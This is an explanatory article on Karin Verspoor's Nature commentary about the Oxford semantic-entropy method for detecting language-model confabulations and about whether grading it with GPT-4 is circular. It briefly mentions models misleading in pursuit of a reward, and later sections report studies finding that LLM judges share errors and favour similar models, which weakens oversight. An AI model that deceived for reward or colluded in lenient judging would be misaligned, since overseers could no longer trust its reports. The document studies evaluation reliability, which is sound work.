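# Karin Verspoor's Nature commentary "Fighting fire with fire" and the use of language models to detect language-model hallucinations

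## What Verspoor's commentary said

"Fighting fire with fire" is a commentary by the computer scientist Karin Verspoor on using large language models to catch the mistakes of other large language models. *Nature* published it in June 2024 as a News & Views piece, the journal's format for an expert's brief assessment of a research paper that appears alongside. The paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) at the University of Oxford, described a way to tell when a model is probably making up an answer. The method puts the same question to the model several times and has a second model check whether the answers agree in meaning. The Oxford group used yet another language model to test this method, and Verspoor's sharpest reported remark concerns that test.

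Verspoor took no part in the study. She is dean of the School of Computing Technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne, and much of her research is on extracting information from clinical texts and the biomedical literature, according to her staff profile, RMIT University's *Karin Verspoor*. She had also co-written *Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction of Pre-trained Models for Text Regression* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2022), which studied models that read a text and predict a number from it, and measured how reliable those models' estimates of their own uncertainty are. Farquhar and colleagues, who studied models that write their answers freely, cite that paper as an example of research on simpler settings.

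This account of the commentary is based on the publisher's press release and news reports, not on the commentary's full text. All quotations below from the commentary come from the press release, which Springer Nature issued and which appears as *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* on Scimex, an Australian science-news site.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to produce new text one small piece, or token, at a time. A token is often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, explains that a fluent and confident answer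 can still be wrong because this process does not look up facts. Errors and outdated claims in the training text also pass into the model.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for plausible output that is false or unsupported. Farquhar and colleagues start from a common definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and observe that people now apply the term to a vast range of failures. Their research group, OATML, wrote in a 2024 blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, that the word has come to mean "almost every kind of being wrong". The group saw no reason to expect all these errors to share one mechanism, and so no reason to expect a single remedy.

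They therefore picked out a narrower kind, which they called confabulation, where an answer is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random choices. To test for this, one can ask the question again in the same words. If the substance of the answer changes, the model was not drawing on anything stable.

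In the paper's own medical example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, although the instructions are identical. KRAS is a gene whose protein works as a switch for cell growth, and some mutations leave the switch on (Jaber, *FDA Approval of KRAS Inhibitor Sotorasib for Lung Cancer Hailed as Milestone*, US National Cancer Institute). The G12C mutation puts the amino acid cysteine at position 12 of the protein. Sotorasib bonds irreversibly to that cysteine and locks the protein in its off state (detailed in Campana, De Bellis and colleagues, *RAS Inhibitors*, 2026). G12D puts a different amino acid there, so sotorasib cannot bond to it in the same way.

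The two answers differ by one letter but identify different groups of patients. US regulators first approved sotorasib in May 2021, for people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer who had already had other treatment and whose tumours carry G12C. About 13% of people with that type of cancer have the mutation. Someone who asks a model the question once gets one of the two answers, in the same assured tone either way, and has no sign that asking again might have produced the other.

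The definition excludes several kinds of error. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time, so asking again does not expose the error. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude cases where a model misleads in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think grouping all of these together as hallucination is unhelpful, because similar symptoms have different causes.

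Accounts of what causes confabulation differ slightly. The press release attributes it to a lack of knowledge in the model, and a news article in *Scientific American* to the randomness with which models generate text. These explanations can both be true. When a model has learned a fact well, nearly all of the probability is on answers with the same meaning, so chance affects only the phrasing. Otherwise, the probability is spread over several meanings, and chance determines which one the model gives.

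Not everyone has adopted the Oxford usage. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* treats "confabulation" as a more accurate name for hallucination, covering any plausible but false content that a model generates without awareness of its falsity or intent to deceive. This includes consistent errors, which Farquhar and colleagues deliberately excluded from their 2024 definition. A reader who applies the wider sense to their *Nature* paper will greatly overestimate what they claimed to detect.

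### What the commentary is reported to have argued

According to news reports, Verspoor wrote that hallucinations occur regularly and can cause harm if nobody detects them. In its coverage of the Oxford paper, TIME recalled that a tribunal had made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had mistakenly offered a passenger, and that a US judge had fined two lawyers $5,000 after ChatGPT supplied a court filing with citations to nonexistent cases. In the lawyers' case, the harm came from the delay in discovering the error, which a detector is meant to prevent.

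She also reportedly wrote that the frequency of hallucinations is not known. Farquhar and colleagues did report one count in their *Nature* paper. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, checked the 150 factual claims by hand, and found that 45 were wrong. They chose obscure subjects on purpose, so this 30% error rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

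A large later study of question answering from documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), asked 35 models about things that do not exist and counted how often each invented an answer. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the shortest length in the study, each model's best rate under any settings ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 49.50% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 17 models exceeded 25%. With 200,000 tokens, every model's rate was at least 10%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists results from a different test, which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The lowest rate listed is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the next lowest is 11%.

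These figures modify Verspoor's point rather than overturn it. Each is the frequency for one model on one kind of question, and they differ by a factor of forty within a single study. None of them is the rate at which LLMs hallucinate in general, and it is doubtful that such a number exists. They also count invented answers of every kind, without separating out confabulations, the ones that would change if the question were asked again.

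The commentary's title refers to the number of language models involved. According to the press release, an LLM detects the hallucinations and "a third LLM" evaluates the detection, which Verspoor described as "fighting fire with fire". In the paper's main experiments, models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families wrote the answers, and GPT-3.5 compared those answers with one another to see which meant the same thing. GPT-4 then acted as an "LLM judge", deciding whether an answer from the first model was right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, which the dataset supplies as correct.

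The method itself uses only the first two models. Farquhar and colleagues used the third, GPT-4, to mark answers in their experiment, since they needed to know which answers were wrong to check whether the method had flagged them. Simple text matching would not have worked well because sentence-length answers rarely match a short reference answer word for word.

Verspoor's warning concerned this third role. She wrote that using an LLM to evaluate a method that depends on LLMs "does seem circular, and might be biased". Her remark is about the evidence for the method rather than how it works. If GPT-4 graded poorly, the published scores would be inaccurate, but the method would still flag the same questions.

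The sentence also combines two different complaints, circularity and bias. The circularity complaint is one of principle. People want a detector because they distrust LLMs as judges of fact, but here an LLM is used to confirm that the detector works. The bias complaint is that the judge's mistakes might favour the method under test, whereas random marking errors would mostly make it harder to tell a good method from a poor one. Such bias could arise if, say, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, both tended to treat two different answers as equivalent. This can be tested, and Farquhar and colleagues did compare GPT-4's marks with human ones. Verspoor hedged her claim with "seem" and "might", and neither the press release nor the news reports credit her with finding an actual bias.

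Verspoor's last reported point was that it is still unsettled whether the approach truly controls the output of LLMs. The method itself only gives a question a score, and a high score means that the model's answers to it vary a lot in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could use the score to refuse to answer such questions, warn the user, or bring in a search engine, and they measured how much accuracy improves when the system refuses. The system would still give the model's remaining answers unchanged, including any error the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not guarantee factuality", so their view on this point seems close to Verspoor's.

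### Her remarks to Scientific American

Separately from the commentary, Verspoor spoke to a reporter about the paper. Her comments, in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, deal with the scope of the work, not with how its authors evaluated it.

Verspoor said that the same thing can be said correctly in many different ways, which is "a challenge for any system". The Oxford method is designed to solve this problem. The magazine gives the example of two sentences, one saying that John drove his car to the store and the other that John went to the store in his car. A program that compares only the words counts these as two different answers and may classify the model as unsure. Farquhar described the problem in almost the same way in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024),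 saying that earlier approaches could not separate uncertainty about what to say from uncertainty about how to say it.

Her other remarks are more cautious. She said people can trust LLMs "to a certain extent", but "there has to be a limit", and that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space". Farquhar made a similar point about the paper's scope in the same Oxford release, where he called semantic uncertainty, the quantity his method measures, "only part of the story".

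Still, "one little corner" seems to conflict with the paper's claim that confabulations are a principal category of the errors models make. Both could be true, since one kind of error out of many may account for a large share of the total. The evidence for that large share is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues inferred it because their method predicted wrong answers better than a rival that can in principle also detect other kinds of error. The inference is reasonable for the questions they used. But they withheld the background passages that come with some of those questions, partly to induce confabulations, because the models did too well when they could read them. An LLM that works from a supplied document, as many now do, makes a different mix of errors, and confabulations may be a smaller share of them.

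## How the method uses one model to check another

The method gives each question a score called semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this score in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), using older models and shorter answers. In the 2024 version, the model under test answers each question ten times, the second model groups the answers by meaning, and a formula turns the groups into one number.

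### Drawing the answers

Farquhar and colleagues asked for each answer in one short, complete sentence and sampled the ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. To exclude very unlikely tokens, the group limited each pick to the 50 most likely tokens, and among those to the ones that make up the top 90% of the probability. Only the random seed changed between answers.

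They also drew an eleventh answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and marked it right or wrong. They used the entropy of the other ten answers to predict whether the eleventh was wrong.

### Grouping by meaning

Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, a test known as bidirectional entailment. The test includes the question as context because a short answer like "Paris" implies nothing on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The implication must hold in both directions because a specific answer usually implies a vaguer one. For example, "KRAS G12C" implies "a mutant form of KRAS", but the vaguer answer could refer to a different mutation.

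In the main experiments, one prompt gave GPT-3.5 the question and two of the answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A second prompt asked the same with the order reversed. The software compares each of the ten answers in turn with the first member of every existing group. If the answer matches, it joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Checking one member is enough as long as sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

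GPT-3.5 never judges whether an answer is true. The prompt does not ask it to, and it has no reference answer to compare with. If all ten answers wrongly say that sotorasib targets G12D, they form a single group, just as ten correct answers would, so the method cannot catch a consistent error.

This limited role is also the best reason to think the second model can do its job. Recognizing that G12C and G12D are different answers doesn't require knowing what sotorasib binds to. OATML reports that checking for shared meaning was generally much easier for LLMs than answering the original question. Some knowledge of the subject still helps. In one case, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, where the difference matters. OATML recommends checking real examples of the grouping before using the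 method in a product.

Researchers have measured how often the grouping is right in several audits. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to classify entailment, and compared its decisions with hand labels on 300 answers. DeBERTa agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on a second dataset. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy with a larger model from the same family. Most of that model's errors were wrong splits, often of wordy refusals that were equally uninformative. Wrong splits make the model being checked look less certain than it is, while wrongly merging answers has the opposite effect. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa and general-purpose LLMs, and chose GPT-3.5 for the main experiments because it agreed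 well with human raters and led to good detection.

Their paper includes a case where the method failed. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups. It then flagged a probable confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the reference answer was 1998.

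Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, considers a looser rule that would fix this case by letting a bare year match any date within it. But "2000" would then match both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Matching would no longer be transitive, so the groups could depend on the order in which the answers arrive. No fixed rule seems likely to work for every question, because whether the exact day matters depends on why someone asked.

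### From groups to a number

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers have smaller products simply because they contain more tokens. Farquhar and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up, an adjustment that they say has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescaled the totals so that they sum to 1. The semantic entropy of a question x is

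SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

where c stands for one meaning, P(c|x) is the rescaled probability of its group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero when all the probability is on one meaning, and it is highest when the probability is spread evenly over many.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows why answers have to be grouped by meaning before the entropy is calculated. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94, because the three strings have the same probabilities as before, even though the model now puts 90% of its probability on the right city. Merging the two Paris answers first lowers the entropy to 0.33.

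The formula requires token probabilities, which companies that run commercial models do not always provide. GPT-4's were unavailable when the Oxford researchers ran their experiments, so they devised a discrete version that replaces P(c|x) with the share of answers in each group.

Here is how the discrete version would score the question about sotorasib, with invented counts:

| Ten answers to the same question | Discrete semantic entropy (natural logarithm) |
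|---|---|
| All ten say G12C | 0 |
| Six say G12C, four say G12D | 0.67 |
| All ten name different targets | 2.30 |

The entropy in the middle row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67. If all ten answers named G12C but each was worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30, the same as for ten different targets.

An entropy threshold means little unless the base of the logarithm is known. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 questions about medical images, repeating each question fifteen times. They used base-10 logarithms, so the maximum entropy for fifteen answers was 1.18. They discarded questions that scored above 0.3, which means a question would be kept even if the model split nine to six between two diagnoses, for a score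 of 0.29. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained, and GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 63.8% on the 499 that remained.

Ten answers can also miss meanings that the model rarely produces. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare this with a problem in ecology, where a small sample of animals misses some species. They found that the discrete version with ten answers gives values that are too low on average, using an estimate from 100 answers as the truth. But they found it about as good as the full version at telling right answers from wrong ones. That task depends on how the questions rank by score, and the ranking can still be useful when all the scores are too low.

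### How well it predicted wrong answers in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, with 400 test questions from each:

- TriviaQA contains trivia questions.
- SQuAD contains general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia passages.
- BioASQ covers the life sciences.
- NQ-Open consists of real questions that people typed into Google.
- SVAMP consists of mathematical word problems at elementary-school level.

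Six models answered the questions: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. That makes 30 combinations of task and model. All six are now old, and OATML noted in 2024 that newer models had already appeared by the time the paper came out.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so it ranked about 79% of such pairs correctly. The share of errors it catches is a different figure that depends on the threshold the user sets, and a threshold low enough to catch most errors will also flag some correct answers.

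Naive entropy, one of three other approaches compared with this score, averaged 0.691. It applies the formula to the exact wordings without grouping them. Since this is its main difference from semantic entropy, the gap of about 0.10 is a fair estimate of what the second model contributes.

P(True), which averaged 0.698, comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues for the AI company Anthropic. The model receives a list of its own sampled answers, labelled "brainstormed ideas", and must say whether one proposed answer is true. The score for that answer is the probability the model assigns to "true". To help the model, the Oxford group also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, which it did not do for semantic entropy.

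The comparison with P(True) is the most instructive because both methods start from the same kind of repeated answers. P(True) has a model judge whether an answer is true, while semantic entropy has a model judge only which answers agree. Semantic entropy gave better predictions, but some of its advantage may come from using a stronger model, since GPT-3.5 grouped the answers, whereas for P(True) the model under test judged its own. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models.

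Embedding regression, which trains a simple statistical classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be correct, averaged 0.687. It derives from another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, who retrained an entire language model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. Both versions need training questions with known answers, and the Oxford group found that its simpler classifier did worse when those questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy does not have this weakness because it needs no training.

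The semantic-entropy scores were steady across models, between 0.78 and 0.81 for the different families and sizes, and the discrete version performed similarly. A steady average can still hide large differences between subjects. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) ran both versions again on the smaller Falcon model:

| Dataset | Standard version, AUROC | Discrete version, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.828 |
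| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| NQ-Open | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| SVAMP | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.655 |

These results vary a great deal by subject and hardly at all by version. The method did best on the life-science questions and much less well on those from SQuAD. The average over the five datasets is about 0.74, somewhat below the range in the *Nature* paper.

The method's scores on newer models are similar but vary more. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models on TriviaQA and got AUROCs from 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B. Chejarla tested the discrete version on eight open models, some of them large, and six tasks. The average AUROC was 0.784 with ten answers per question, close to the 2024 figure, 0.765 with five and 0.733 with three. *A Systematic Evaluation of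 Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also found that AUROC generally rises with the number of answers. Following OATML's advice that "5 or so is plenty" therefore loses a little accuracy.

Chejarla's average is evidence for the entropy step more than for the second model, because he grouped the answers by matching numbers, option letters or tidied-up text. When he instead used a small entailment classifier on the two short-answer tasks, the scores fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a check of 200 pairs the classifier had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. Answers of a word or two may vary too little in phrasing for a meaning check to correct more errors than it introduces. The result for naive entropy suggests that the check is more useful for full sentences.

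Semantic entropy also outperformed a measure based on wording on medical questions. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* used 1,670 questions from the membership examination of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which reflects how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The grouping step succeeded on only 30% of the questions, but the scores were informative even where it was incomplete.

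### Checking a whole biography

A paragraph makes many claims at once, so asking whether two paragraphs mean the same thing is not much use. Writing each sentence afresh and comparing the versions does not work either. One version may describe a person's family and the next their profession, which shows that the model has no fixed order for its facts but reveals nothing about whether it knows them. For the biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-covered people, Farquhar and colleagues turned the text back into questions:

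1. An LLM splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, without giving away its specific facts.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The discrete version of semantic entropy scores the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

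If a biography gave a birthplace, one of the questions might ask where the person was born. Three new answers naming three other towns would suggest that GPT-4 had made up the town in the biography. Including the original claim in the comparison ties the score to the biography's text and helps reveal when GPT-4 has interpreted a question in a completely different way.

The researchers grouped answers differently than in the main experiments. DeBERTa replaced GPT-3.5 because it gave better results on their training examples, and the rule was looser. Two answers counted as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" would belong together. GPT-4 refused to answer fairly often, which the older models rarely did. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available",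 the researchers set that question's uncertainty to the maximum.

On the 150 claims, the method had a higher AUROC than the two alternatives tested. One asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), asked GPT-4 that question ten times and measured the share of "yes" answers. But when a system refused the 20% of claims with the worst scores, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with the method.

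The group found nothing to correct in how the LLM split the biographies into claims. Most of the procedure's errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious aspect of the claim. Asking for two batches of three questions improved coverage, but the method can't check a detail that none of the six questions asks about, even if GPT-4 is very uncertain about it.

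## Is it circular to judge the method with another language model?

In the main experiments, GPT-4 judged whether each sentence-length answer meant the same as the dataset's reference answer. If a dataset gave several reference answers, matching any of them was enough. The average AUROC of 0.790 depends on these judgements.

The reference answers came with the datasets, not from any model in the experiment, so GPT-4 did not need to know the right answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method for judging without supplied reference answers, in which the judge first answers the question and then uses its own answer as the reference. When that answer is wrong, the judge may penalize correct answers. This method would be fully circular, because a language model would supply the answers used to judge language models.

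Farquhar and colleagues also checked GPT-4's marks against human ones, and they used GPT-4 because it gave the best results of the options they tried. The news site Singularity Hub put the agreement at slightly over 90%. A recent judge that was given reference answers did about as well, matching human marks on 92.67% of 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents. In 15 of its 22 mistakes, it rejected an answer that people accepted.

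Some of the evidence in the *Nature* paper doesn't involve a judge model. In a separate set of experiments, the Oxford researchers had the models answer as concisely as possible and used a formula to mark each answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer. Kuhn and colleagues had also relied on word overlap in their 2023 study. The Oxford researchers marked the biography claims by hand, so semantic entropy's higher AUROC there can't be an artefact of GPT-4's marking. But that test is small, with only 45 false claims, all from one model.

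### When a judge's mistakes matter

At 90% agreement, one mark in ten is still in dispute. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that the effect of such mistakes on an AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score.

Suppose they are unrelated, so that among truly correct answers, and among truly wrong ones, the judge is no more likely to slip on a high score than on a low one. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

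measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The mistakes pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the scores are too low, but with enough questions the methods stay in the right order. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8, and a measured AUROC of 0.790 corresponds to a true one of about 0.86. Random mistakes by GPT-4 would therefore have made the Oxford method look worse than it was.

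If the judge's mistakes and the detection score have a common cause, the distortion can differ between methods and change their ranking. The measured AUROC is too high if the judge tends to accept wrong answers that the model gave confidently, and too low if it tends to reject correct answers that the model gave confidently.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter for semantic entropy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 change when someone asks again, and 10 are consistent errors. Suppose also that semantic entropy rates a steady answer as more certain than a changing one 90% of the time, and that it can't tell a steady correct answer from a consistent error. The true AUROC is (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.80. The measured one depends on where the judge goes wrong:

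| The judge's mistakes | Agreement with people | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.80 |
| 10% of marks, at random | 90% | 0.74 |
| All 10 consistent errors marked as correct | 90% | 0.90 |

The last two rows have the same agreement rate, but one AUROC is too low and the other is too high. So an agreement rate of slightly over 90% doesn't rule out the bias Verspoor suspected. It would help to know which answers GPT-4 and the human markers disagreed about.

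If GPT-4 marked consistent errors as correct, the scores of both semantic entropy and naive entropy would rise, because a wrong answer that the model being tested repeats in much the same words gets a low entropy under either method. The gap between the two scores might therefore not change much. The claim that confabulations are a principal category of error would suffer more. If GPT-4 had accepted many consistent errors, they would not have been counted as wrong answers, and confabulations would have seemed to make up a larger share of errors than they did.

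### What Santilli and colleagues found in practice

To see whether related mistakes occur in real evaluations, Santilli and colleagues scored eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models, using seven ways of marking answers. With everything else kept the same, changing how answers were marked changed the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

Much of the trouble came from the length of the answers. One popular marking scheme, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that an answer shares with its reference, in the same order. Its usual form penalizes extra words, so a long correct answer can fail. Some uncertainty methods also give long answers higher uncertainty. When such a method flags a long correct answer and ROUGE-L then marks the answer wrong, the false alarm counts as a success. Counting the words or letters in an answer competed well with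 real uncertainty methods under schemes of this kind, but came last under LLM judges.

The researchers then had four people mark each of 450 answers. The two language-model judges, AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with the people best, and their marks did not depend on the length of the answer. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Qwen2.5-72B received the same prompt that the Oxford group had given GPT-4. The 450 answers all came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen2.5-72B, so this check doesn't show how well Qwen2.5-72B marks answers from models in other families.

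This somewhat supports the Oxford paper's use of an LLM judge, since the automatic alternatives seem to be worse at marking sentence-length answers. Using word overlap instead of GPT-4 would have introduced a known bias to avoid a possible one.

Santilli and colleagues do add a caution similar to Verspoor's. If the same model both marks the answers and forms part of the uncertainty method, its mistakes in the two roles are likely to be related, which could inflate the method's score. They expect the effect to be limited because such mistakes are fairly rare. The Oxford experiments used different models for the two roles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the tasks were very similar because both models had to decide whether two answers to a question meant the same thing.

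The BSkyB question shows how shared errors could bias the evaluation. GPT-3.5 caused a false alarm by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. If GPT-4 had done the same, it would have marked the model's main answer, the full date, wrong against the reference, 1998. The false alarm would then have counted as a correct detection, and naive entropy, which rightly raised no alarm, would have been counted as missing an error. This would favour semantic entropy over its rivals, which is the kind of bias that matters most for the paper's main comparison. Nothing published shows how often the two models were too strict on the same question.

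### How often models share mistakes

Three studies suggest that choosing a judge from another company does less to avoid the problem than one would expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

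Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine language models judge, from their own knowledge, whether a large set of models had answered 8,707 free-text questions correctly. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much their answers agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For example,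 Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers (51% against 41%).

The most recent figures are for much stronger models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each judge saw two responses to a prompt and chose the better one. On 400 pairs from a standard test, the judges were 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 would mean the errors were unrelated). They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three, that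 is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

On the same test, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07. A difference in capability therefore reduced the correlation much more than a difference in company did, although the small models were also far less accurate. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to know why the strongest judges' errors are correlated.

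In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, which none of these judges did. Those in the studies by Kim and by Goel had no reference answer, and those in the study by Hossain chose between two responses, which can be partly a matter of preference. The evidence supports the idea that language models share blind spots, but it counts against the *Nature* paper only if those blind spots also affect a judge that has been given the right answer.

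### Does a reference answer solve the problem?

An early study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found no significant tendency for judges to favour their own answers when they had a reference. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still mark other answers to it correctly.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) set a harder test by replacing the reference with a different answer, so that a judge following its instructions would have to change its marks. When the new reference matched what the judges had learned in training, they marked almost as accurately as with the original, so they were able to do the comparison. When the new reference conflicted with what they had learned, they tended to go by their training instead.

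The two findings are compatible. A sound reference answer rarely conflicts with what a capable judge has learned, and a judge that merely lacks the answer is unlikely to depart from the reference. The judge is more likely to err when it has learned a different answer from the one in the dataset. If it learned a common misconception from text on the web, a model trained on similar text may well repeat that misconception every time. The judge would then mark consistent errors as correct, as in the last row of the table above.

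We don't know how often this happened in the Oxford experiments. It can't have been very common if GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 90% of answers, and some of the disagreements were probably ordinary mistakes. Datasets also contain wrong reference answers, and in those cases a judge that relies on its own knowledge may mark more accurately.

### Semantic entropy under other marking schemes

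If GPT-4's marks had created the method's advantage, the advantage should shrink when other researchers use other judges. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy and five other detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three of the datasets from the *Nature* paper. It marked the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers. These are the average AUROCs for four of the methods:

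| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Eigenscore and effective rank measure the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy was the most stable method overall. It also scored highest of the six on both models under the LLM judge, though not under ROUGE-L.

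Semantic entropy uses a language model to compare meanings, so an LLM judge might favour it. But its own score fell by 0.07 on Mistral and rose by only 0.01 on Llama, and it came first mainly because the other methods' scores fell more. The researchers also had people mark 200 answers, chosen because ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed about them. The LLM judge's agreement score with people was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L.

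Some of the study's other results are less favorable to semantic entropy. Its score on Mistral, on a measure called PR-AUC, fell from 0.909 to 0.685 when the LLM judge replaced ROUGE-L. But PR-AUC depends heavily on how many answers are wrong, and ROUGE-L had marked far too many wrong. It put Mistral's accuracy on the Google questions at 7.8%, while the LLM judge put it at 39.0%. Part of the fall therefore reflects the lower count of wrong answers rather than worse detection.

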